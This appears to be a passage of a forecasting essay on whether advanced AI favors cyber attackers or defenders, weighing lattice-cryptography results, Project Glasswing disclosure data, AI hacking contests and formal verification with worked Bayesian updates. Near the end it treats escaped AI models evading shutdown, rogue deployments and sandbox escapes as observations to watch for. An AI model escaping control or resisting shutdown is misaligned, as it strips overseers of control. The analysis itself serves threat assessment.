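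On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattice problems because these seem hard even for quantum computers. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern.

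Ignoring smaller factors, the algorithm's running time is:

n^(c × log n)

Here n measures the size of each structured component, and c grows with the number of components. If c stays fixed, this expression eventually grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. "Eventually" is important, as an example with an invented c of 16 and base-2 logarithms shows:

| n | An attack that takes 2^n steps | An attack that takes n^(16 × log n) steps |
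|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,600 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^4,096 |

The second attack is far too slow to be practical at n = 256 but much better at n = 65,536. The more secure versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add components, which raises c.

Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. Their review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation to break the present standards than older attacks do, and the older attacks are already far from practical. Even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of the standards. The reviewers expect the attack to improve, but don't know whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.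 They recommend continuing to adopt the standards. NIST (2026), the agency that sets them, also said it remained confident in them.

Some of the results help defenders. The models found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern, and other papers in the collection strengthen the theory behind these lattices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen and its confidence in unstructured ones had risen.

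Two days later, American security agencies disclosed a separate problem. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. They have not said which methods are affected. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used method, was "broken". Cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read the messages it protects.

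### What each camp can take from the cryptography results

Pessimists can fairly say that a general-purpose AI found an attack that specialists had missed. Mowshowitz concludes more generally that AI will gain unexpected capabilities as well as expected ones. The discovery supports Demski's view that people can't name every plan in advance, since nobody could have put this algorithm on a list of attacks to prepare for. It is much weaker evidence that an unforeseen plan would succeed, because the attack doesn't work on any system in use. The HAWK result also counts against the idea that AI's advantage must come from thoughts beyond human reach, since some of that advantage comes from trying combinations that experts had not got around to.

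Optimists can fairly say that the standards survived and that defenders heard first. *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) calls the lattice paper "a total nothing result" because its algorithm would need an impossibly large quantum computer and Recht doubts that anyone will ever build a useful one. The reviewers reached a similar conclusion about the paper's practical danger. But Recht's judgment is a poor guide to AI's abilities, because the difficulty of building quantum computers has no bearing on how hard the algorithm was to discover. Recht also wrote a day before the agencies announced the undisclosed weaknesses. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), one cryptography engineer infers from the government's advice that these may include an attack that runs on ordinary computers. Such an attack would be a threat even if no one ever builds a useful quantum computer.

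Experts who accept that the result matters have also had to revise their views. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but he stressed that current encryption was in no imminent danger. In a later addition, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson says the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the part of the running time that grows with the number of components.

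The episode is better evidence about the importance of access than about whether superhuman mathematics favors attackers or defenders. The companies with the strongest models found the weaknesses, told the government and began replacing their own encryption. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. If a hostile government's model had found the weaknesses first, the same mathematical ability would have helped attackers. The defenders' lead may also be short. OpenAI has reportedly told its researchers to stop working on cryptography, but Schneier expects this to help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

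A forecaster should avoid counting the lattice result twice. It is evidence about AI's mathematical ability and, separately, weak evidence about the security of structured lattices. Someone who had already raised their estimate of AI's mathematical ability when an Anthropic employee posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month should raise it little further because of the lattice result.

### When news about hacking is news about capability

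An example shows how much a belief about hacking can matter even if hacking plays no part in the danger. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and an optimist puts it at 1%. They agree that a vastly superhuman AI would bring a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, with or without hacking, and that there is almost no danger otherwise. The pessimist thinks someone is 60% likely to build such an AI this century, and the optimist thinks 3%. Both think attackers are 90% likely to win if such an AI exists and 40% likely if it doesn't.

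The pessimist's overall chance that attackers win is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.4), or 70%, the same as in the worked estimate. If defenders win instead, the pessimist's chance of superhuman AI becomes:

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ 0.3 = 20%

A third of that is 6.7%.

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Defense wins | 6.7% | 0.2% | 6.5 |
| Offense wins | 25.7% | 2.2% | 23.5 |

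In this example, secure computers prevent no catastrophes, but proof that defenders will win would still close about two-thirds of the gap between the two people, compared with a little over a quarter in the worked estimate. It would do so only because it is evidence that superhuman AI is less likely. If both people first learned that superhuman AI was coming, they would each put the chance of catastrophe at 33%, and learning who wins at hacking would not change that number.

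The direction of the change depends on the missing premise. Suppose the pessimist agrees with Holley that better AI helps defenders, and thinks defense is 70% likely to win if superhuman AI exists and 30% likely if it doesn't. Proof that defenders will win would then make the pessimist think superhuman AI is more likely, and would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to about 26%.

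The reason defenders win matters too. If they win because a law forces utilities to change their passwords, that is no evidence of how capable AI will become, and a pessimist whose view of hacking follows from capability should stay close to 20%. An AI that works by itself for 15 hours to get through a hardened network is better evidence, because the planning and persistence it needs are useful for many other tasks. This pessimist's view depends mainly on how far AI will surpass people, so an optimist trying to change it would do better to argue about that than about how fast companies install patches.

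## Observations that would separate optimistic from pessimistic views

Most news about AI and hacking gives neither optimists nor pessimists a reason to change their minds. An observation can separate the two camps only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. For example, both camps expected the number of discovered software flaws to rise, optimists because defenders would use AI to clear out old bugs, and pessimists because they think software is full of holes. If both camps thought a rise was 95% likely, seeing one does not change how much they disagree.

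A useful test is an event that is much likelier if one side is going to win. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist from the worked estimate agree that an event has an 80% chance of happening if defense is going to win and a 20% chance if offense is. The pessimist gives defense a 30% chance of winning and the optimist gives it 70%, so their forecasts of the event are:

pessimist: (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 38%

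optimist: (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 62%

Neither result would greatly surprise either person, so it would take several such tests to show whose view of hacking is better. Both people also have to write down their forecasts beforehand, because it is easy to believe afterwards that you expected the result.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardened test network, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to KBY Technologies. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. So professional test builders had underestimated how fast AI was improving, though only at hacking a network that nobody was guarding.

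### What early access did for defenders

The best measurement so far comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large American organizations that had access with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could have joined.

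Mosk counted the flaws that each group disclosed in public databases during the six months before and the six months after the launch. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth among the Glasswing firms is the effect of access. The data give some support for that assumption. Disclosures in the two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before access, and the method found no effect when Mosk moved the launch date back a year in the analysis.

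Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that had averaged 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Each firm's own security team had been finding about four of the published flaws a month, and now found 32. The firms took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported. But they may have a backlog that the public can't see, since Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the extra disclosures amount to only about 470 a month.

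Attackers' behavior matters more for the offense-defense balance. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk compared the number of exploited flaws with that of 26 large firms outside China and found no change.

Both findings can be true because discovering more flaws can lower the share that attackers exploit even when the number they exploit stays the same. If firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, the share is 1.4%. If AI then finds another 1,200 flaws that no attacker is using, the share falls to 14 in 2,200, or 0.6%.

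Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive, because only 13 firms had access and attackers exploit few flaws. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Chinese firms are also an awkward comparison, because the first evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in their products typically appears 175 days after disclosure, compared with the same day for Glasswing firms. The comparison with the 26 other firms also showed a fall of about two-thirds, but over three months. Over one month the fall was not statistically significant.

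If defenders are now finding flaws before attackers do, attackers should eventually have fewer zero days to use. That had not happened by September. But most of the zero days attackers used in those months were probably developed before the launch. Attackers also use only about four a month against these firms, so even a large fall would be hard to detect so soon.

Optimists can point out that attacks did not double when disclosures did, even though attackers learn where to look from every disclosure. Pessimists can answer that attackers did not have Mythos. Defenders had the better AI during the study period, so both camps would have expected them to do fairly well.

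Public code for exploiting the Glasswing firms' flaws increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, while attacks stayed flat. Mosk says this is expected if attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that pay best. This result should worry optimists more, because AI agents could remove that limit by doing the work themselves.

### The model or the money

It is unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws was harder to judge, because spending on searching for them had risen sharply at the same time. Mosk's comparison has the same problem, since Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the program. A firm that spent as much on an older model might also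 have found many more flaws.

Counting flaws can also miss some of the benefit. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, valued the model partly because it helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Critics called Wiblin's explainer video about the model alarmist, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he was "50/50" on the title's question.

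### A contest between equal AIs

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between AI agents on Hack The Box, a website where people practice hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's. Attackers and defenders all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

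| Result | Share of the 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and nobody gets in | 15.2% |

The defending agents were far ahead of the attackers when patching one flaw counted as success, but there was no significant difference between the two sides when defenders also had to keep the machine's services running. The defenders often changed settings that were fine, which is the kind of accident that Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned could happen when AI is used on live systems.

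With so few matches, the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers', so the absence of a significant difference doesn't show that the sides were equal. The setup also helped defenders, who started with administrator passwords and had to hold out for only 15 minutes. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software. The study is still useful evidence against the claim that attackers win automatically when both sides have the same AI.

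### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system, took 20 person-years, so this kind of work now takes far less human labor.

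The guarantees are narrow. For one library used with RISC-V chips, the proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, and it covers only programs that do one thing at a time. The project is good evidence that defenders will be able to afford much more verification, but it doesn't show how often attackers would get into a product built from verified parts.

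### Warnings from people who investigate attacks

Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks the balance has already shifted to attackers. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that this would once have taken at least ten days. In April it forecast that attackers would have abilities like those of Mythos within a year, and by August it was seeing what it called the early waves.

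Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. One successful intrusion also can't show how many others failed. The case supports the claim that AI makes attackers faster more strongly than the claim that defenders can't keep up.

The British evidence changed in the autumn. In September, Martin noted no rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models and hacking software that security testers had designed for their own work.

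The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers exploited, and said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though later tools may be quieter. Optimists and pessimists both expected attackers to adopt AI, so a rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't by itself favor either view. Some of these attackers would have struck without AI, but nobody knows how many.

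### Six observations to watch for

The thresholds and dates in the tests below are illustrative. A prediction is labeled "documented" if someone has published one pointing the same way, and "inferred" if it follows from the camp's arguments. Some documented predictions come from security specialists who gave no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so those predictions reflect a view about hacking more than the position of either camp.

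| Observation | Deadline | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model finds fewer than five serious flaws in a heavily searched version of Firefox | End of 2028 | Yes (documented) | No (inferred) |
| A sandbox made of verified software survives a year of public attempts to escape it | End of 2028 | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Attackers exploit at least twice as many new flaws in Glasswing firms' products as before the program | End of 2028 | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
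| A government or AI company confirms the theft of a leading model's weights | End of 2028 | No (inferred) | Yes (documented) |
| An escaped model keeps running for 30 days while people try to shut it down | End of 2028 | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| A cyberattack kills at least 1,000 people | End of 2030 | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |

**Flaws in hardened code.** Holley of Mozilla predicted that defenders can find every flaw in Firefox, but he gave no date. A stronger model found 271 flaws, up from 22, which is what a pessimist would expect if every improvement in AI uncovers more. If the next two models found 30 and then three in the same version, after Mozilla had fixed the earlier flaws, few would seem to remain.

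Testers would have to use the same version of the software throughout, because new code brings new flaws. They would also need to give each model the same budget. Otherwise, if a company cut its spending on the search, it might look as if there were no more flaws to find. This is the reverse of Epoch AI's difficulty with Glasswing.

**Verified software.** Both camps probably expect the proofs themselves to withstand today's models, so they are more likely to disagree about whether an attacker can go around one. A developer could test this by building a sandbox from verified software and offering $1 million to anyone who gets out, with or without AI. Buterin's confidence in formal verification suggests that the sandbox would hold. Ruthenis's worry about bugs in the checking program, or proofs of slightly the wrong thing, suggests that it might not, though he was writing about a superintelligence.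 An unclaimed prize wouldn't prove that the sandbox held, because someone who found a way out might quietly sell it to a government for more than $1 million.

**Attacks once strong models are public.** The NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the ones that solved Zero Energy. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen expects every model to pass the firm's hacking tests by about March 2027. So 2028 may be the first full year in which ordinary attackers have tools as good as those the Glasswing firms had in 2026.

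In an average month before the program, attackers exploited about 6.5 of these firms' new flaws within three months of disclosure, so the threshold would be 13 a month. A smaller rise could easily be chance, since Mosk's counts are precise enough to rule out only large changes.

As of September, attackers had not increased their use of zero days, and Sanabria suggests this may be because flaws that are years old still get them in. The number of newly exploited flaws could therefore stay low even if defense were losing, so researchers would need to count attacks through old flaws too. If those attacks also fell, a low number of newly exploited flaws would be much better news for defenders.

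**Stolen weights.** In AI 2027, China steals the weights of a leading American model. Someone who believes defense is strong should expect laboratories to prevent such thefts. This is hard to check, because a careful thief leaves no sign and a victim may keep quiet. Suppose a theft by 2028 is 50% likely if offense is going to win and 10% likely if defense is, and that the public learns of one theft in five. The chance of a publicly known theft is then 10% in the first case and 2% in the second, so the absence of one would be only weak evidence for defense.

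| | Offense is going to win | Defense is going to win |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody confirms a theft | 10% | 2% |
| Nobody confirms one | 90% | 98% |

A confirmed theft of model weights would be strong evidence that offense is going to win, because it would be five times as likely in that case as it would be if defense were going to win. Years without a confirmed theft should reassure people very little, because that outcome would be only 1.09 times as likely if defense were going to win. Investigators would also have to establish how the thief got access, because a theft by an insider would be weak evidence about hacking.

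An escaped model surviving for 30 days outside its developer's computers would help separate the two views. The July 2026 incident would not count, because the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers. METR warned in mid-2026 about more robust rogue deployments, but its warning concerned agents on a company's own computers and did not predict 30 days of survival outside them. The main confounder is human help, because someone who secretly pays for a model's servers could keep it running without the model having to hack anything.

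This test could affect optimists more than the others, because the skeptics of 2023 said they would raise their estimates tenfold if testers found that an AI was merely able to survive in this way.

A cyberattack that caused mass deaths would be one of the weaker tests in the table, though it would be the most frightening event. On the 2023 study's cyberattack question, the median forecast was 20% in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics. If the same forecasts applied here, an attack would shift the odds toward the concerned group's view by a factor of two, while the absence of one would shift them toward the skeptics' view by a factor of only nine-eighths.

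NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, but such attacks needn't kill anyone. Not everyone who worries about AI expects hacking to harm ordinary people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, predicted in a post that AI hacking would seem extreme to security professionals but have almost no direct effect on random Americans. One surprised reader thought attackers would probably compromise quite a bit of consumer software before people could update it.

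The threshold doesn't depend on whether the attackers used AI, because RAND's question about attacks on infrastructure showed how hard that can be to determine. Counting deaths would also be difficult, because some patients who died while a hospital's computers were down would have died anyway, and during a war it might be impossible to separate the effects of hacking from those of bombing.

### How far one result would move the estimates

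Suppose one of these tests produces evidence that is four times as likely if defense is going to win. The pessimist had given defense a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by four makes the odds 12 to 7, so the pessimist now gives defense 12 chances in 19, or about 63%. In the worked estimate, the pessimist's chance of catastrophe was 14.4% if defense wins and 22.4% if offense wins. The new estimate, in percent, is:

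pessimist: (12/19 × 14.4) + (7/19 × 22.4) = 17.3

Evidence of the same strength for offense would move the optimist, who had given offense a 30% chance, in the same way:

optimist: (7/19 × 0.76) + (12/19 × 1.56) = 1.3

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Evidence for defense | 17.3% | 0.84% | 16.5 |
| Evidence for offense | 21.6% | 1.3% | 20.4 |

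A second, independent result favoring defense equally strongly would lower the pessimist's estimate to 15.4%, and a third would lower it to 14.7%. More evidence of this kind could not lower it below 14.4%, the estimate the pessimist would hold if certain that defense will win.

Results are often less independent than they look. Two studies of the same 13 Glasswing firms would share any peculiarity of those firms, so the second should count for less. A ratio of four is high for a single study, and no result so far seems to reach it, because each study either gave one side an unusual advantage or produced a result that both camps could have expected.

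### Whether evidence from present models carries over

A pessimist may accept all of these measurements and still deny that they show much about superhuman AI. Recent experience partly supports this view. Anyone who took GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy as proof that the network was secure would have been proved wrong within months. Firefox's developers could have made the same mistake by assuming the browser was secure after they fixed their first 22 bugs.

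Evidence that an attack can succeed is more likely to hold for later models than evidence that it can't. A more capable model can presumably break into any network that today's model can, and it may also succeed where today's model fails. This gives pessimists some reason to treat successful and failed attacks differently, but only if the network stays the same. Defenders will have better AI too, and results from one generation of models don't show which side will gain more from the next.

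Other evidence, such as a correct proof about a program, depends less on how clever the attacker is. How long a hospital takes to install a patch depends on its staff and its old equipment, so measuring that delay now helps predict what a much stronger attacker would face. The measurement could even understate the risk if the stronger attacker also needs less time to write an exploit.

The worked update can include doubt about whether a result carries over. Suppose the pessimist thinks there is only a 25% chance that evidence from present models has any bearing on superhuman ones. If it does, the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if defense is going to win and a 20% chance if offense is. If it doesn't, the chance is 50% either way. The overall chances are then:

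if defense is going to win: (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.5) = 57.5%

if offense is going to win: (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.75 × 0.5) = 42.5%

The evidence is now only about 1.35 times more likely if defense is going to win than if it isn't, and it lowers the pessimist's estimate from 20% to 19.5% instead of 17.3%. Someone who discounts good news this heavily should discount bad news, such as the result from Zero Energy, nearly as much or have a reason not to.

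Researchers could reduce the doubt by repeating the same contest with each new generation of models. If both sides always had the newest model and defenders did better each time, that would be stronger evidence about future systems than any single match. Researchers could also give the attackers a model six months newer than the defenders' and put a human security team on the network. This would test Kokotajlo's fear that defenders with AI six months behind would lose, at least as it applies to hacking. Nobody can yet run this contest with a superhuman attacker, but if defenders' losses rose sharply as the attackers' lead grew from three months to six to twelve, optimists would have a specific reason to worry about a larger lead.
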